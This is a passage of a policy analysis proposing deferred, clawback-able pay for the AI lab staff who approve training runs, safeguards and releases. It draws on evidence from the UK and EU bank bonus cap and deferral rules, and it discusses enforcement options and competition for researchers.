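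The regulator would also need a register of covered staff. New York requires developers to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), but a pay regulator would need to know about individuals. Each lab could send a yearly list showing each person's role, the decisions they took and how much of their pay was deferred. Unlike the PRA's list, it should include the people the lab considered and left out. The regulator would have to guard this register closely, because a list of the few dozen people who can approve a training run or weaken a safeguard would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies.

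Some labs already appear to keep records of decisions, judging by OpenAI's logs and promised notes on its advisory group. The regulator would need the right to see such records without waiting for an incident. Otherwise it could check a lab's list of risk takers only against job titles, which the lab can change.

Pay data is harder to find outside the company. Filings by listed companies show what a few top executives earn, and the SEC is considering changes to "rationalize" those disclosures. A regulator could not learn about a research lead's share awards from the filings, with or without those changes. The lab would have to report each award separately, with its value, vesting dates and any earlier cuts.

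Expert staff may be the scarcest resource. Ordinary supervisors can check whether a lab deferred half of someone's bonus and compare its list of material risk takers with approval records. But deciding whether a researcher's choice of training rewards was reckless requires someone who could have done the researcher's job, and few such people would work for a government salary. The regulator could limit this problem by basing malus on breaches of clear procedures and hiring outside experts for harder cases.

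### Foreign parents and local offices

A regulator can most easily reach people who work in its own territory, but in most countries those aren't the people who decide on releases. A British rule limited to OpenAI's UK subsidiary could defer a good deal of pay without reaching the executives in California who make those decisions. OpenAI could also avoid the rule by moving the few relevant UK staff to an office in another country.

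The EU is better placed to enforce a pay rule because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a covered model there, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A pay rule could likewise require any developer that offers a model in the EU to show that it defers the pay of the people who make decisions about that model. The obligation would fall on the company, so the EU would not need direct authority over an engineer in San Francisco.

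This approach also has limits. A lab might delay a model's European release to avoid the rule, which would leave its American decision-makers with the same incentives. A model that a lab uses only internally, like the prototype in the Hugging Face breach, may never reach the European market. The American government might also object to Europeans regulating the pay of American employees.

California is better placed than either, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and the state can legislate on employment contracts. But its authority over people also ends at its borders. SB 53's whistleblower protections, for example, cover employees based in California. A state pay rule should also cover employees based elsewhere who take part in the relevant decisions, so that a lab could not avoid the rule by moving a release committee to Seattle. Courts might not accept such a rule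 for people who work entirely in another state. A federal law would avoid most of these problems within the United States.

### Voluntary code, auditor, licence or statute

A voluntary code could take effect soonest. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories could add pay deferral to those controls without waiting for Congress, and a common standard would reduce each lab's fear of losing staff to the others.

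However, the accord is not legally enforceable, and the Financial Stability Forum expected voluntary pay reform to unravel as banks competed for staff. Labs have changed their own safety commitments before, as Anthropic did with its rules on pausing. Competing labs that agree on how to pay workers also risk breaking antitrust law, so the government might have to approve any common terms.

An auditor could check whether a lab follows its pay policy, so the regulator would not need to hire a large staff. The auditor could take a sample of releases, trace who approved them and see whether those people were on the lab's list of material risk takers. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and the original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Such firms could also check compliance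 with pay policies.

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If the lab writes its own definition of a risk taker, the auditor may confirm that the lab has correctly applied a bad definition. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, unless the law requires a different arrangement. An auditor's check therefore seems useful as a supplement to a rule but rather weak as a replacement.

A licensing requirement would give a regulator the most leverage. If labs needed permission to train or release the most capable models, the regulator could refuse permission until a lab had an adequate pay policy. The regulator would rarely have to prove a past breach in court. Bank supervisors have similar leverage.

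But none of the laws described above requires labs to get a licence to train or release a model, and creating one just to regulate pay would be strange. The threat of withdrawing a licence may also be too large to use. A regulator is unlikely to stop a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars from operating because it left four people off its list of material risk takers, and the lab would know this. Small developers would find a licence hardest to get, which could protect existing labs from competition. If governments introduce licensing for safety reasons, however, adding a pay condition would take little extra work.

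A statute is the option most likely to cover every lab, including those that refuse to sign codes. It can override contracts, give the regulator access to records and let employees appeal against cuts to their pay. Section 956 shows how slow this route can be, and a statute with detailed criteria could soon be out of date. By 2029, a compute threshold written in 2026 might cover far too many developers or miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

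Congress could avoid some of these problems with a short statute requiring large developers to identify the people who approve training, safety and release, defer part of their variable pay, and keep the supporting records. The statute could let one agency adjust the criteria for identifying these people, with an auditor checking each developer's list. It should also include a simple default rule, perhaps deferring 40% of variable pay for four years, that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline.

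## The bonus cap and the competition for AI researchers

If Congress made labs defer 40% of some employees' variable pay, the labs could raise other pay to make up for the delay, and the employees could leave. Banks and bankers have had similar choices since the financial crisis, but much of the research on their responses concerns the EU's bonus cap. The cap limits the size of a bonus without delaying it, so this research is only indirect evidence about deferral.

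### The cap and its repeal in the UK

Since January 2014, EU law has limited a material risk taker's variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if the bank's shareholders approve. A trader with fixed pay of €300,000 can receive a bonus of up to €300,000, or €600,000 with approval. Lawmakers hoped that capping bonuses would make reckless bets less tempting.

The UK applied the cap as an EU member and kept it after leaving. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it ended. Critics had long complained that the cap made it harder for UK banks to compete for staff with New York, Singapore and Zurich. In June 2022, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, ruled out lifting it. His successor, Liz Truss, announced that September that her government would abolish it, and the PRA and FCA removed it on 31 October 2023.

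The cap had mattered much more in the UK than elsewhere. In 2011, variable pay at UK banks averaged about 200% of fixed pay for senior material risk takers and 260% for the others. At banks in the rest of the EU, the average was already well below 100%, so most of them had little to change.

### What banks did with pay

Banks mostly replaced the lost bonuses with fixed pay. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used confidential data on material risk takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. It compared people whose bonuses exceeded 175% of fixed pay, close to the 200% limit, with colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%. In the following year, fixed pay grew about 5 percentage points faster for the people near the limit, while their total pay growth was not significantly different. The banks raised role-based allowances more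 than salaries. These allowances come with a particular job, and the bank can change them when the person moves to another one.

Only about 4% of the sample was near the 200% limit, so the change probably added little to the banks' fixed costs. But those people had the largest bonuses relative to their salaries, and the change left less of their pay subject to malus.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, found the same substitution among top executives at 45 large EU banks in 14 countries, using data from 2010 to 2016. They compared executives whose contracts allowed bonuses above the cap with executives whose contracts already complied. Banks raised fixed pay and lowered the maximum bonus for the first group, leaving its expected pay roughly unchanged.

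The repeal did not simply reverse this. De Angelis and colleagues compared eight UK banks with 34 EU banks, using pay in 2022, 2024 and, where available, 2025. Relative to the EU banks, variable pay for the UK banks' top managers rose by about 32%, their fixed pay fell by about 15%, and their total pay rose by about 19%. Total pay for other senior managers rose by about 17%. Below senior management, total pay rose modestly, and the split between fixed and variable pay did not change significantly.

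De Angelis and colleagues think total pay rose because the cap had restrained competition between banks, and removing it let them bid against one another again. Executives may also have used the repeal to obtain a raise, although the increases extended well beyond the few people at the top. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who gives up £100 of guaranteed pay will usually want more than £100 of uncertain bonus in return.

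The same paper offers weaker evidence that the cap reduced pay when it was introduced. After 2014, pay per employee fell by about 10% at UK banks and 19% at other EU banks, relative to large US banks. The cap probably explains little of this, because pay fell more in the countries where the cap constrained hardly anyone. The figures also cover all employees, many of whom were never subject to the cap.

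### Whether executives left, and whether banks became safer

Banks had warned that the cap would drive away their best people. Colonnello and colleagues found no significant increase in voluntary departures among the executives it affected, and the more skilled and experienced ones were no more likely to leave. Average turnover rose, but chief executives of poorly performing banks accounted for the increase, and many of those departures were probably dismissals.

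This is only partly reassuring, because the study covers executive directors, who may have fewer comparable jobs to move to than traders or AI researchers. Banks also kept the directors by protecting their expected pay, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stayed if their pay had been cut as intended.

The cap did not clearly make banks safer. Colonnello and colleagues found no reduction in risk at the banks with more affected executives, and several measures of risk rose. They call their evidence suggestive, partly because the affected executives already differed from the others. One explanation for the result is that a manager with a large guaranteed income has less reason to be cautious.

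De Angelis and colleagues found no significant increase in tail risk after the UK repealed the bonus cap. But UK banks borrowed more relative to their assets, and their shares became 15% to 22% more sensitive to market movements. Shareholders did not obviously benefit, since share prices did not improve relative to those of EU banks and return on equity fell by about 2.6 percentage points.

Sensitivity to the market therefore seems to have risen both when the cap was introduced and when it was repealed. Both changes may have had that effect, for different reasons, but at least one of the studies may instead have measured the effect of other events. The eurozone debt crisis overlapped with the cap's introduction, and Truss announced its repeal in a budget that caused turmoil in UK markets. The study of the repeal also has share-price data for only six UK banks.

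A bonus cap would be a particularly bad fit for an AI lab. Suppose a researcher receives a salary of $400,000 and $3 million of shares a year. To keep total pay the same under a 100% cap, the lab would have to raise the salary to $1.7 million and cut the shares to $1.7 million, which would move $1.3 million a year out of reach of malus.

### What happened when banks deferred more pay

The UK's Remuneration Code of 2010 required banks to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's bonus for at least three years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the code. Both groups became riskier for the financial system after 2010, but the increase was smaller at the banks, which is what the regulators wanted. According to De Angelis and colleagues, however, this difference disappears when UK banks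 are compared with EU or US banks.

Kleymenova and Tuna also found that unforced departures of chief executives were more common at UK banks than at other UK companies. This is the best evidence that a deferral rule can make a firm lose people it wants to keep. But it concerns only chief executives, and running a British bank soon after the financial crisis was unattractive for other reasons.

A later change allows a closer comparison because it affected only some of a bank's employees. In 2016 the UK raised the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for certain senior staff. Sakalauskaite and Harris followed staff at five banks from 2014 to 2017 and found that total pay rose about 3% more for those with longer deferral periods than for their colleagues.

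The increase was 3.7% for people who moved to five years, but there was no significant increase for those who moved to seven, even though they should have wanted more compensation. The 2016 sample included only 74 of them, and the researchers had limited the influence of very high pay figures, which may have hidden an effect. Some of the affected staff may also have been due a promotion.

The longer wait explains only part of the 3%. At a discount rate of 4% a year, spreading a fully deferred bonus over three years costs the employee about 7.5% of its value, and spreading it over five costs about 11%. (Sakalauskaite and Harris give the extra 3.5% as the cost of moving to seven years, but the calculation matches five.) Banks deferred only about half of each bonus, and bonuses were about half of total pay, so the extra delay cost employees a little under 1% of total pay. The rest of the 3%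 could be compensation for the greater risk of losing the money, or it could be unrelated to deferral.

Banks also softened the rule's effect by deferring less of the affected staff's bonuses. Some had been deferring a larger share than the law required, and this extra share nearly halved.

The paper did not find that longer deferral moved pay from bonuses into salaries. Fixed pay rose faster for the affected staff, but its share of their pay did not increase significantly compared with their colleagues'. This weakens the UK regulators' argument that a shorter deferral period would bring pay back into bonuses. The clear evidence of a shift from bonuses into salaries comes from the bonus cap.

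### Why a longer wait can backfire

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) gives a theoretical account of when forced deferral works. A bank cannot directly observe how carefully a manager handles risk, so it has to judge by results. Waiting helps because bad results take time to appear. But the manager would rather have the money now, so a bonus loses value to them with every year of delay.

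In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, an earlier paper by Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, the employee must both win business and be diligent about it. The employer can see new business immediately, but a lack of diligence shows up later as defaults or cancelled contracts. An AI researcher is in much the same position, since colleagues can see at once that a model performs well but may take years to learn that its training was careless.

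The figures below are invented and much simpler than the published model. They show the tradeoff for a $100 bonus and an employee who discounts the future at 10% a year. The employer cancels the bonus if it discovers carelessness before the payment date.

| Years of delay | Chance of discovering carelessness | Value today to a careful employee | Value today lost by being careless | Bonus needed to be worth $100 today |
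|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $91 | $18 | $110 |
| 2 | 35% | $83 | $29 | $121 |
| 4 | 60% | $68 | $41 | $146 |
| 8 | 75% | $47 | $35 | $214 |

If the bonus stays at $100, the incentive to be careful grows until year 4 and is weaker by year 8. By then the employer has discovered a few more problems, but the employee no longer cares much about the money.

If rivals are competing for the employee and the employer must keep the bonus worth $100 today, it has to promise more as the delay grows, and all of the promised money is at risk. The careless employee then stands to lose $60 with a four-year delay and $75 with an eight-year one, so competition makes the incentive stronger. But the employer must promise $214 for the eight-year bonus, nearly 50% more than the $146 for the four-year one. An employer may decide that so much care isn't worth the price and pay a salary instead.

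Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that moderate deferral requirements reliably encourage care only when the manager has a good enough alternative to the job. Otherwise, the effect depends on how information about outcomes arrives over time. They also conclude that very strict requirements always backfire. Leading AI researchers have excellent alternatives, which favours a moderate rule, but it is much harder to say what counts as moderate because nobody knows how quickly labs discover their mistakes.

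### Buying out a recruit's deferred pay

Competition can also entirely remove the incentive that deferred pay creates. Suppose a researcher has $1 million of deferred pay at one lab and has skipped a safety test there. A second lab hires the researcher and replaces the $1 million they forfeit by leaving. When the first lab discovers the skipped test, it has no deferred pay left to cancel, so the researcher loses no money.

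The EU rule described earlier allows replacement pay to be cut because of what happens in the new job, but not necessarily because of what the recruit did in the old one. The PRA went further with buy-out rules that took effect in January 2017, which require the recruit's new contract to let the new bank cut the replacement award if the old bank decides that the recruit was guilty of misconduct or a failure of risk management. The two banks also exchange information about the forfeited award so that the new bank knows what it is replacing.

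A lab version would work only if the law covered both the researcher's old lab and the new one. An old lab angry about losing a valued researcher could also abuse it by declaring that the researcher had been reckless, and the new lab would have trouble checking this without seeing its rival's confidential records. An independent body should therefore decide disputed cases.

A neater solution is to let people keep their deferred pay when they leave, with the old lab still able to apply malus. The new lab then has no lost pay to replace. It could still promise to cover any later malus, so the rule would have to prohibit that too. The rule should also treat any large joining award as a buy-out up to the amount forfeited, whatever its label in the contract.

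### How AI labs compete for researchers

Sums like these are small compared with the largest packages Meta offered in 2025, when it tried to build a new AI group quickly by recruiting from its rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 20 people moved from OpenAI to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by giving some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars.

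In April of that year, OpenAI also shortened the wait before its ordinary share awards begin to vest, and in December it abolished the wait. Labs have therefore been competing to pay people sooner, and a lab that introduced deferral on its own would be making its staff wait longer.

Staff continued to move between AI labs in 2026. In January Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. In February Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, one of the jobs that a role test would most clearly cover.

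Frequent job changes make deferred pay more useful but also harder to impose. De Angelis and colleagues cite a theory that competition for bankers lets them change jobs before the risks they took materialise, which makes it hard for employers to tell who is good. A researcher who changes labs every two years could build a good reputation on models whose faults appear in the third year.

### The price of a four-year wait

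How much more would a lab have to pay someone to accept deferral? Suppose the lab owes an employee $1 million now and instead pays in four equal instalments, at the end of each of the next four years. To leave the employee no worse off, the total X must satisfy:

X/4 × [1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + 1/(1+r)³ + 1/(1+r)⁴] = $1 million

Here r is the employee's yearly discount rate. The sum in brackets is about 3.546 when r is 5% and 2.855 when it is 15%. The table shows the pay needed on top of the $1 million. All the figures are illustrative and assume that the deferred money earns no return.

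| Terms | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal yearly instalments | $128,000 | $401,000 |
| Everything at the end of year 4 | $216,000 | $749,000 |
| Four instalments, with a 5% chance of losing the whole award unfairly | $187,000 | $475,000 |

If a rule deferred 40% of variable pay, a person with $1 million deferred would have a total award of $2.5 million. The extra pay in the top row would then be about 5% or 16% of that total.

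If each person has $1 million deferred, the top row comes to between $4.4 million and $13.6 million a year for the 34 people the role test identifies at the invented lab. For the 3,000 people the €750,000 pay threshold might cover, it comes to between about $380 million and $1.2 billion a year. This difference is a strong practical argument for covering few people.

Deferring shares should cost less than the table suggests, because the employee receives any increase in their price during the wait. Someone who expects the shares to do well and has no plans to sell might ask for very little extra pay in return. But a researcher who already owns $44 million of the company's shares, the reported average at Anthropic's listing price, may badly want to sell some.

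### How labs and their staff might respond

Banks responded to the cap by raising fixed pay, and labs might do the same under a deferral rule. The banks' experience is only partly comparable, because a cap penalises a high ratio of bonus to salary and deferral does not. Labs also like to pay in shares, which saves cash for computing. But raising the salaries of 34 people would be cheap, and applying the rule to every lab wouldn't prevent this, since they could all raise salaries. A regulator may need to require that covered staff receive a minimum proportion of their pay in a form subject to malus.

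Departures to other employers are harder to predict from the bank studies. Most executives stayed at their banks under the cap because the banks compensated them, and a lab could do the same for a small group. But AI researchers can probably move more easily than bank directors. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, and investors have been eager to fund researchers who start their own companies. Losing even three of the 34 could matter a great deal if they run the most important training work.

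Covering all labs at once would help most with the competition for researchers. If only OpenAI deferred pay, a researcher could avoid deferral by joining Anthropic, but not if both labs deferred it. The UK evidence that a shared rule can restrain bidding between employers probably doesn't apply, though, because deferral doesn't limit how much a lab can offer.

The rule would not cover start-ups or foreign labs. Exempting a start-up that cannot yet train a dangerous model would do little harm to safety, and the rule could begin to apply when the start-up trained a model above a set size. Labs in countries without the rule are a bigger problem. Moving abroad is a large step to take to avoid a four-year wait for part of one's pay, but a few people might do it for a large enough offer. A lab could also move some of its decisions abroad without relocating any staff.

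Applying the rule to all labs would do little to stop researchers from refusing covered jobs. A researcher could turn down a seat on the release committee and keep doing much the same research at the same lab on ordinary pay terms. The bank studies don't measure refusals like this. The 3% rise in pay after 2016 suggests that the premium needed to fill covered roles may be modest, but the affected bankers already held senior jobs and had fewer ways than researchers do to keep their status without them. A lab could pay such a premium, provided it deferred that pay as well. If it still couldn't fill the roles, the rule would have made safety worse.

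Deferral could also make people stay too long if, like ordinary vesting, it made them forfeit money by resigning. Labs would probably welcome this, and it might reduce poaching, at least until rivals began to buy the awards out. But it would also make it more expensive to resign over safety, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. Covering only a few people wouldn't make this harmless, because they would be the people who know most about a lab's dangerous decisions. Covering all labs wouldn't either, because someone who resigns in protest may not want to work at any of them. This is another reason to let people who leave keep their deferred pay, and to cut it only for what they did while they were at the lab.
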